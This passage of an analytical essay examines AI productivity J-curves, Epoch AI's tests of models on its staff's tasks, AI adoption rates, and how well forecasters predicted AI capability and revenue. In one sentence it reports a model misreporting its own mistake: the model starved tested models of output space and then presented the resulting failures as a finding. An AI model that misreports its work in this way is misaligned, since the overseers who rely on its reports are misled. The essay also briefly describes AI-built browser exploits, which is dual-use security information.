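Measured productivity falls by a fifth in the first year and then rises by 56% over the next two. If the redesign is counted, productivity never falls, and the total gain is 25%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same kind of correction for American investment in computers and software, and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure.

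Executives who report little effect from AI so far may therefore be at the bottom of the J-curve. But a failed redesign of work produces the same first-year figures as a successful one, so any company whose AI project has lost money can claim to be there. A better sign is whether the company is redesigning its work at all. If staff use AI only to write the same reports a little faster, the company has made no investment that could produce gains later.

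### Epoch's test on its own work

Part of the delay comes from AI itself, because a model can score well on tests and still fall short of what an employer accepts. Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

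Epoch marked the models' work against a checklist of what it would expect from an employee, with 100% meaning that it could hand the task over. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read.

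Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its capabilities index. None of the six met the standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A test of 11 tasks at one research organisation cannot show how AI would do in an accounts department. It also probably understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. A test that drops tasks as AI masters them will make AI look unready even as it improves. Employees also rarely give an AI system a task and accept whatever comes back, since they can correct it and ask again.

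Hong and colleagues say the 65% score may explain why AI's economic effect has lagged behind its scores, since someone has to find and fix every mistake. Suppose a report takes an employee four hours. If checking an AI draft takes one hour and repairing it takes two, AI saves one hour. Once the drafts are reliable enough to use unchecked, it saves all four. The score has risen by about half, from 65% to 100%, but the time saved has quadrupled. A manager who judges AI by the hours it saves today will see very little improvement for a while and then a large jump.

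The same gap exists in paid freelance work, though it can narrow quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which still failed on about five projects in six. Some of the rise may come from better software around the model rather than the model itself, but that makes no difference to a client.

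### Effects that need few users

The slow-change position is weakest on effects that do not depend on wide adoption. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users to the flaws they repaired. Firefox has more than 200 million users, and a single attacker with a few thousand dollars could use such a method against any of them whose browser was not up to date.

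Slow adoption makes this problem worse. An organisation that takes a month to install updates has always been vulnerable for that month, but attackers used to need scarce skills to exploit the delay. If attackers adopt AI within weeks while defenders take years to change their procedures, the historical lags are a reason for alarm. Security officials who are reassured by *AI as Normal Technology* have drawn the wrong lesson. Kapoor and colleagues themselves call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

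AI research is the other case. Only a few companies have to reorganise their work for AI to speed up this research, and METR's November assessment suggests that Anthropic already has. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that AI was still far from doing such research alone, but it can speed up researchers a great deal without replacing them. Human researchers had just published a training technique in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye asked recent models that had never seen it to invent one as good. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

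Faster AI research shortens the first of Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages and leaves the others unchanged. In the insurance example, it saves less than a year out of 15. Faster research matters much more to a government worried about what an attacker or a rival state could do with the newest model.

### How fast people have taken up AI

Critics also say history is a poor guide because people have adopted AI faster than earlier technologies. In August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, up from 45% a year before. At a similar point, the personal computer had reached about 20% and the internet about 30%. More than a billion people worldwide now use AI, and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily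 use has more than doubled.

Companies have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau found that fewer than 4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 9% did by mid-2025. When the Bureau asked more broadly about AI use in any part of the business, about 18% of firms reported it at the end of 2025. By then a majority of working-age Americans had used AI, surely including some employees of firms that did not report using it.

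The effect of AI depends more on how much people use it than on how many have tried it. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about an earlier round of the Bick survey, when 40% of adults had used generative AI but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. By August 2025 it took up 5.7% of working hours, and workers reported savings equal to 1.6% of all hours, or about 38 minutes in a 40-hour week. METR's trial with programmers is a reason to distrust self-reported savings, but even if accurate, these are modest for a technology that half the country has tried. They support the view that depth of use lags far behind first use. But hours of use are becoming a poorer measure of depth, because an agent can work all night on an instruction that took two minutes to write.

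### When unused capability catches on suddenly

Organisations could quickly catch up with what AI can do. Video calls were good enough for many medical appointments years before 2020, but American rules on payment and licensing kept them rare. When the pandemic came, the government waived many of those rules. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid for about 840,000 remote visits in 2019 and nearly 53 million in 2020. Within a few weeks, doctors and patients changed habits that had seemed fixed. A shortage of staff or a competitor with much lower costs could speed up the adoption of AI in the same way, although a company cannot waive the law as a government can.

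*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, suggests that their essay stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Participants in Meikle's experiments found pleasant forecasts easier to believe, which makes that plausible. A chief executive who would rather not reorganise the company should be wary of how convincing the historical lags seem.

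Earlier technologies also did not improve after installation the way AI does. A factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy one. When a supplier replaces the model behind a claims assistant, every insurer that uses the assistant gets the new model, often without a new contract. An insurer that spent three years preparing its records, staff and checks for a weak model may need only weeks to give a strong one much more of the work. The Census Bureau's adoption rate would not change, because the insurer already counted as a user.

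## Have forecasts of AI capability been too low or too high?

The four views imply different things about past forecasts. Forecasts of AI capability should have been too low if people misread compounding growth or rely on old information, and too high if they believe sales claims. Economists who expect slow change can accept either result for capability, but they would expect forecasts of revenue and other effects to have been too high.

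Since 2021, researchers have run several contests in which people made numerical forecasts of AI progress. Most participants were specialists or practised forecasters rather than executives or ministers, so the results show how well people do when they know the subject and try hard.

### A first surprise in mathematics

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest with prizes for forecasting the best scores on four AI tests over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems, on which the best system then scored about 7%. The combined forecast for the end of June 2022 was 13%. Google's Minerva model scored 50%, far outside the range the forecasters had thought likely. Their forecasts were also too low for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where they expected 57% and the best system reached 68%.

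The forecasts were close on the other two tests, which used images and video. For recognising actions in short videos, the forecast was 73% and the result 75%. For classifying pictures that someone has altered to fool the system, the forecast of 70% was slightly too high, since the best system reached 67%. Both large misses were on tests of language models. The mathematics forecast would have looked much better with a deadline a few weeks earlier, because Google published Minerva in the last days of June.

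### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

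| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were unrelated, the chance of all four would be about three in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and two in 1,000 by the experts'. But progress in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one big surprise than four. It was still a bad miss, because a well-calibrated forecaster, whose probabilities match how often things happen, should see a 2.3% event about once in 43 tries.

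The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes respectively that year, but the machines captured about 10,000. So the participants were not simply sceptical about technology. Hydrogen plants and carbon capture need money, sites and construction crews, while AI developers can test an improvement on a computer. This is the distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor draw between methods and their use. On that reading, the tournament's participants underestimated how quickly AI capability would improve and overestimated how quickly green technology would be rolled out.

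Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or about figures that move slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

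A ministry could easily extend the trend first and then ask anyone who wants to depart from it for a reason. The institute also found no link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so an official can't settle a dispute about the 2040s by checking whose forecasts for 2025 were more accurate.

### The 2025 survey of people who follow AI closely

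AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its followers to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 people answered. According to Epoch AI, the respondents were fairly junior and expected a lot from AI. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the median forecasts and the results.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
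|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
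| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were about right on capability. Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI read the reasons some participants gave for their forecasts on Cybench, the largest miss. Some had noted that the test was hard without extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

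The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, for two reasons. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the real total was about $6.4 billion, which explains a factor of 1.4. The forecast also implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, when it grew about 4.8-fold from the correct starting point, which explains another factor of 1.4. Old data and underestimated growth therefore contributed about equally to the error.

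Revenue is an effect of AI rather than a capability, and it was far higher than expected by people who were more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone. That counts against the economists' view, at least on how quickly customers start paying. Public concern was far lower than forecast, which supports their view. The evidence on dangerous capabilities was also mixed. The median participant gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' hacking risk from low to medium, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks to high. Both happened. It is not very surprising for a single event with a 30% chance to happen, but Epoch AI thinks many participants had underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise.

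In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland reports that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for predicting very fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Their forecasts were more accurate than most on Cybench and public concern, but too high on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he had chosen the scoring method and decided the outcomes.

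### Forecasts of time horizons for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked what the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would be at the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

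The forecast was lower than even the slowest of METR's trends implied. Cotra made a similar forecast in January for the 50% horizon and revised it in March. The table compares the forecasts with what each of METR's doubling times would have given from the same starting point.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Horizon when made | Forecast | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
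|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April (80% success) | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.7 hours | 5.8 hours | 11 hours |
| Cotra, January (50% success) | 5.3 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours | 34 hours | 82 hours |
| Cotra, March (50% success) | 12 hours | over 100 hours | 35 hours | 59 hours | 125 hours |

The LEAP experts' answers look like a mild case of treating exponential growth as linear. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that GPT-5 had set the record with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, eight and a half months before the survey. The survey asked about a date equally far ahead. Adding the gain made over the first period gives 2.6 hours, and multiplying by the same growth factor gives 5.4 hours. The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours is closer to the linear estimate. The comparison is rough because METR changed its collection of tasks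 between August and the survey, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But it is hard to explain why so many informed people would independently expect growth below the long-run average when recent growth had been faster.

Old information also contributed. METR does not measure every model, and its measurements typically take one to two weeks or more. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models for which it had no time horizon. A forecaster who took the published record of 1.5 hours as the state of the art therefore started from a figure that was already too low.

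The panel's longer-range forecast looks worse. The median expert gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Extrapolating from the Mythos result, the slowest trend would reach eight hours early in 2027, and the 131-day trend would reach it in early November 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found the exponential trend continuing on tasks that a computer can check, so there is no sign of the slowdown that the experts' date would require.

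Cotra is an unusually good forecaster who came third in the AI Digest survey. Her January forecast of the horizon at the end of the year started from the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised the forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, she called this forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and of the 19 tasks in METR's collection that would take people more than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year.

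It is harder to say whether this correction went too far than whether the January forecast was too low. If the horizon was 16 hours in early May and doubled every 131 days, it would have reached the January figure by late July and would reach 56 hours by the end of December. Doubling every 89 days would give 101 hours by the end of December. Cotra's new guess therefore requires either the fastest of METR's trends to have held all year or further acceleration, and METR's assessment of Anthropic makes further acceleration plausible. Naam thinks such figures are misleading, but he uses scores on the Epoch index to reconstruct a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September. In the spring, the 50% horizon was several times as long as the 80% horizon. If it was only four times as long on 1 September, it was already past 100 hours.

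Nobody has measured any of these later horizons directly with METR's original tasks, which gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Even the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On this evidence, Cotra's revised figure may prove too high by up to a factor of two, or too low, but it was a better forecast than the one it replaced. Her case also shows a limit of trend extrapolation. She extrapolated, adjusted upwards and was still too low, because the trend had become steeper.

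### Forecasts that ran high

Driverless cars are the best-known case of forecasts that ran high. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected autonomous cars to provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in a number of American cities, so Zimmer and Musk were wrong more about the date than the direction, though by many years. Critics of hype would point out that both men were selling the product. Their forecasts also fit the economists' point about the gap between a demonstration and a reliable service.

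*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes how AI could take over AI research by 2027. Its early milestones came late. When GPT-5 was released that August, commenters on tdo's thread pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 75%, while the scenario had it reaching 85% by the end of the month. The best score was still only 80.9% at the end of the year. The scenario's chart also showed an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Mythos had 3.1 hours in May 2026, and at METR's doubling times, AI would have reached four hours in June or July, about half a year late.

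By November 2026, the scenario looked too slow on another measure. METR assessed that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. The model's most optimistic user, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. He and his colleagues now expect it in 2027.

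This second result is less certain than the first, because a milestone on SWE-bench Verified is a published score, while the speed-up is an estimate for one company based on evidence outsiders cannot see. METR's range is 1.3 to three times the old pace. If AI accounts for the same share of the increase across that range, the speed-up due to AI could be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times, and at the lower end most of the surprise disappears.

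Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps, even though developers had greatly increased the scale of training. The best model passed eight hours in February 2026, six months after the date in his fast scenario.

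Among forecasts of test results, those that were too high missed by about six months, while some that were too low missed by years. In the 2022 tournament, the median domain expert expected the olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, five and ten years too late. LEAP's experts expected the eight-hour horizon in 2030, but it may already have been reached. Driverless cars are the large exception, since forecasts for them were much too high, but those forecasts were about performance on public roads rather than in a test.

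Naam makes the most direct case that current forecasts are too high. On his figures, *AI 2027* implies 80% horizons about 111 times as long as those OpenAI has found on its employees' real work and 114 times as long as Google's. His reconstruction for September gives 133 and 177 times, with the companies' horizons at only 12 and nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. These findings are a serious problem for anyone who uses METR's horizons to predict what AI will do in an office. They do not show that forecasts of METR's horizons were wrong, since those forecasts were of scores on METR's tasks.

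### Tests that run out of room

Some of these scores depend as much on the test as on AI. If AI scores 5% on a test, its score can rise by up to 95 points, but if it scores 90%, its score can rise by only ten. Forecasts therefore tend to look too low afterwards for new, hard tests and too high for tests on which AI was already near the maximum score.

When the forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified for the end of 2025 proved too high, for example, Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had capped the scores, since it estimated that 5% to 10% of questions were faulty. It also noted that all the models it had run on the test had together solved 87% of the problems, so the forecast amounted to expecting one model to do about as well as all of them combined. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, because models had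 seen some of the problems in training and many of the checks it audited rejected correct repairs. The forecast may have been too high partly because forecasters misjudged the test rather than AI.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test, rose much faster. The best score was about 5% when Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A forecaster who had predicted 50% for that date would have been about 48 points too low, but perhaps only a few months late. Measuring forecast errors in time is more useful to planners than measuring them in points, because planners need to know when something will be possible.

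METR's tasks also reached the limit of what they could measure. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete, and five weeks later METR added its notice about results above 16 hours. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

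Longer tasks may not solve this, because time horizons become less meaningful as tasks get longer. Cotra points out that a project of several months is usually a set of smaller jobs that a team can share, unlike a one-hour repair, which several people cannot usefully split. For the same reason, METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. If an agent can do 80-hour tasks, a group of agents might handle much larger projects by dividing them up. Cotra thinks this probably will not fully work, since dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a large human team would need. A forecast of "over 100 hours" will be hard to score until METR and others agree on what it means.

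Whether a forecast was too low or too high can also depend on how capability is measured. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase of that size would move the Mythos result from just below LEAP's median forecast to well above it.

### Which questions the organisers asked

Contest organisers need questions with clear answers, so most of their AI questions are about tests that a computer can mark, where AI has improved fastest. The record of low forecasts may therefore apply to coding and mathematics rather than to AI in general. Newsroom America reported that the models' poor results in November on work that calls for judgement did not surprise Kapoor. But nobody had scored forecasts for such tasks, so we don't know whether specialists would have guessed too high. A company will learn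 little from the contests about when AI can judge which of its projects to cancel.

Small tests make forecasting errors harder to interpret. In late 2025 LEAP's median expert expected the best system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents this as evidence that the panel substantially underestimated progress. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier systems had solved one each, covering three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved two that none of them had. Solving five of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still wrong, since the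 question was about the score, but one model's result on 15 problems is weaker evidence of underestimated progress than a five-year error suggests.

### Disputes over LEAP's wording

Critics have also objected to how the institute asks its questions. One question gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. There was no separate option for panellists who expected less progress than that. A researcher at the institute replied that panellists had to choose the scenario that matched best, so the slow one also covered anything slower.

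The second objection was more damaging. Panellists had to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, but the institute at first published the average answer as a probability. A panellist who expects 30% to choose the slow scenario answers 30%, whether almost certain of that share or only slightly confident in it. The answer therefore doesn't show how likely the panellist thinks slow progress is. In December 2025 the institute changed its wording to match the question.

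The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of unlikely events. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered as "one in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

A forecast of when AI will win on a particular test may not be a forecast of when it will gain the ability the test is meant to measure. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, and the institute's summary called superforecasters the most bullish group. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions,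 objects that many of them expected an early win because of the test's design. The test compares AI with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. It includes many questions on weather, sports and finance, where access to data helps, and its organisers test several AI systems every two weeks, so one may win by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its quotations from participants support the point.

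None of these objections applies to the time-horizon question, where forecasters predicted a number that METR would later publish. LEAP's low forecast of the 80% horizon is therefore one of the better pieces of evidence in this record, though it covers only software tasks.

### What would settle the matter

LEAP's time-horizon question comes due at the end of December 2026, as does the successor to the AI Digest survey, which asked about test scores, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion. The next questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

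More contests of the same kind would mostly repeat existing findings. A better contest would ask each participant what the best AI can do now on a given task, how fast it has been improving, and what it will do in one and two years. Half the participants would first receive the correct figure for current performance. If their forecasts were then about right, outdated information would be the main cause of the error. If their forecasts were still too low, the main cause would be how people extrapolate growth. The revenue forecasts for 2025 suggest that both would contribute.

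To test the other two views, organisers would have to include work judged by people rather than computers, such as Epoch AI's trial of its own staff's tasks, and ask for forecasts of use and savings as well as scores. Critics of hype would expect forecasts for work judged by people to be too high. The economists would expect forecasts of scores to be roughly right, but savings to come later than forecast. Organisers would also need to compare every forecast with a simple extrapolation of the trend, calculated before anyone answers, since a panel adds nothing if it is no more accurate than that extrapolation.

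## What executives and officials expect, compared with specialists

Few executives or officials enter forecasting contests, so the evidence on what they expect comes from surveys. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 do not show that leaders generally expect less from AI than specialists do, as we would see if leaders underestimated growth or relied on old information. Executives predict small effects on their own companies, but most economists also predict small effects on the economy. American security practitioners expect human-level AI about 18 years earlier than a panel of specialists does, though much of that gap probably comes from how the two surveys defined human-level AI and whom they reached.

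### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers asked how AI had affected sales per employee, their measure of productivity, and the number of employees over the past three years, and what effects executives expected over the next three. For each, executives could choose no effect, a small rise or fall of less than 5%, or a large one of more than 5%.

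| Country | Firms using AI | Executives who saw no effect on productivity so far | Average productivity gain expected over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| Britain | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

More than nine in ten executives said that AI had not changed the number of people they employed. Over the next three years, they expected it to cut jobs by 0.7% on average, with larger cuts in Britain (1.4%) and the United States (1.2%). That would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs in the four countries by 2028, not counting jobs at new firms.

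The executives behind these averages had very different expectations. Three-fifths expected no effect on productivity, a quarter expected a small gain, and 12% expected a gain of more than 5%. The researchers calculated the average by counting every small gain as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%, so the 12% account for about 0.9 of the 1.4 points. Even an executive who expects AI to double sales per employee counts as 7.5%. If the top group expected 20% on average, the overall figure would be about 3%. A minority who expect AI to transform their business would therefore barely affect the published average.

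Three-quarters of firms expected to be using AI within three years, but only two-fifths of executives expected any change in productivity, so at least 35% expected to use AI with no effect on productivity. "AI" here included robots, image generation and older kinds of machine learning. Only 41% of firms were generating text with large language models, the technology that METR's time horizons measure.

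Executives had little experience of AI. In a typical week 28% did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. The share of British respondents who never used it fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year, but a finance chief who uses a chatbot for an hour a week learns little about what an agent can do overnight. Researchers who think organisations learn late would expect these executives to underestimate what AI can do.

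The survey cannot show whether executives misjudge the pace of AI progress, because Yotzov and colleagues asked about adoption and effects but not about capability. An executive who has never heard of time horizons and an economist who follows them closely could both predict a productivity gain of 1.4%.

In December 2025, the researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 working Americans. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected a 1.2% cut. Employees also expected a smaller productivity gain than executives did, 0.9% compared with 2.3%. Workers may prefer to believe that AI will create jobs, which would fit Meikle's experiments with pleasant and unpleasant forecasts. They also know less about their employers' plans. British firms that expected job cuts said about two-thirds would come from hiring fewer people,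 which existing staff may hardly notice.

### Checking the executives' forecasts

Yotzov and colleagues trust the executives' predictions partly because the same American and British panels have forecast their own sales and employment for years, and they found those forecasts accurate when they compared them with what happened a year later. But in one pair of their charts, each based on more than 35,000 forecasts, the fitted slopes are 0.49 for sales growth and 0.47 for employment growth. This means that when one executive forecast growth ten points higher than another did, the first firm's sales grew on average only 4.9 points faster, and its employment 4.7 points faster.

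The executives knew which firms would do better but exaggerated the differences. If they do the same with AI, those who expect large gains will be disappointed, and some who expect none will gain more than they expected. Their average forecast could still be about right. But the pattern may not hold for AI, because executives have followed sales throughout their careers and few have comparable experience with AI.

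British surveys allow a more direct check on executives' forecasts. Firms now estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% over the past three years, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* of 5 November 2026, quoted in Heaton's *Half a per cent in three years* (2026). The figure in the winter survey was under 0.3%. Executives had forecast a further 1.9% over three years. Steady progress towards that forecast would have added about 0.5 points in ten months, but the actual rise was about 0.2 points, so the forecast looks too high.

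The forecast looks much more plausible if the gain is compounding. A total gain of 0.27% that doubles every year reaches about 2.2% after three years, an increase of 1.9 points. Two surveys are too few to distinguish slow linear growth from the early part of a doubling curve, and firms' estimates of such small effects are rough. But a board that checked progress against a straight line might abandon a forecast that was on track.

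Earlier expectations about timing look too optimistic. The Bank of England's *How will increasing business use of artificial intelligence affect UK labour demand?* (2024) reports that in autumn 2023 most of its business contacts who had already invested in AI expected productivity gains within two to three years. Just over two years later, 89% of British firms in the winter survey had seen no effect. Critics of hype would expect the gains to always be a few years away. The comparison is loose, because the 2023 answers came from firms that had already invested and the later ones came from firms in general.

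*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) examined large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that those using AI more deeply did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. Outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may have been keener to try AI, which would hide some of its benefit.

Experiments on individual tasks find much larger gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which most experiments in real workplaces found gains of 15% to 30%. This is consistent with small gains for whole firms, because workers still use AI for a small share of their time, 5.7% of working hours in the United States in August 2025. Gains of 15% to 30% in those hours would raise total output by 0.9% to 1.7%, if people used the time saved for other work.

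That range is close to what executives in the four countries predicted for three years ahead. The executives therefore seem to assume either that AI use will grow little or that firms will turn only part of the time saved into sales. Economists who study reorganisation would find the second assumption reasonable, but the first looks doubtful because British executives' own weekly use rose by about half in 2025.

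A more recent survey suggests that managers still expect modest effects. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,250 managers on how they expected AI to affect hiring over the next two years. On a scale where 3 meant no effect, the average was 2.68 for entry-level staff and about 2.82 for experienced staff. "No effect" was the most common answer for both groups, though managers at large firms were more likely to expect less hiring.

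### Economists who expect fast progress and modest growth

Judging whether executives expect too little requires knowing what economists expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants took eight hours on average to answer.

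The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47.4% chance and the rapid one 14%.

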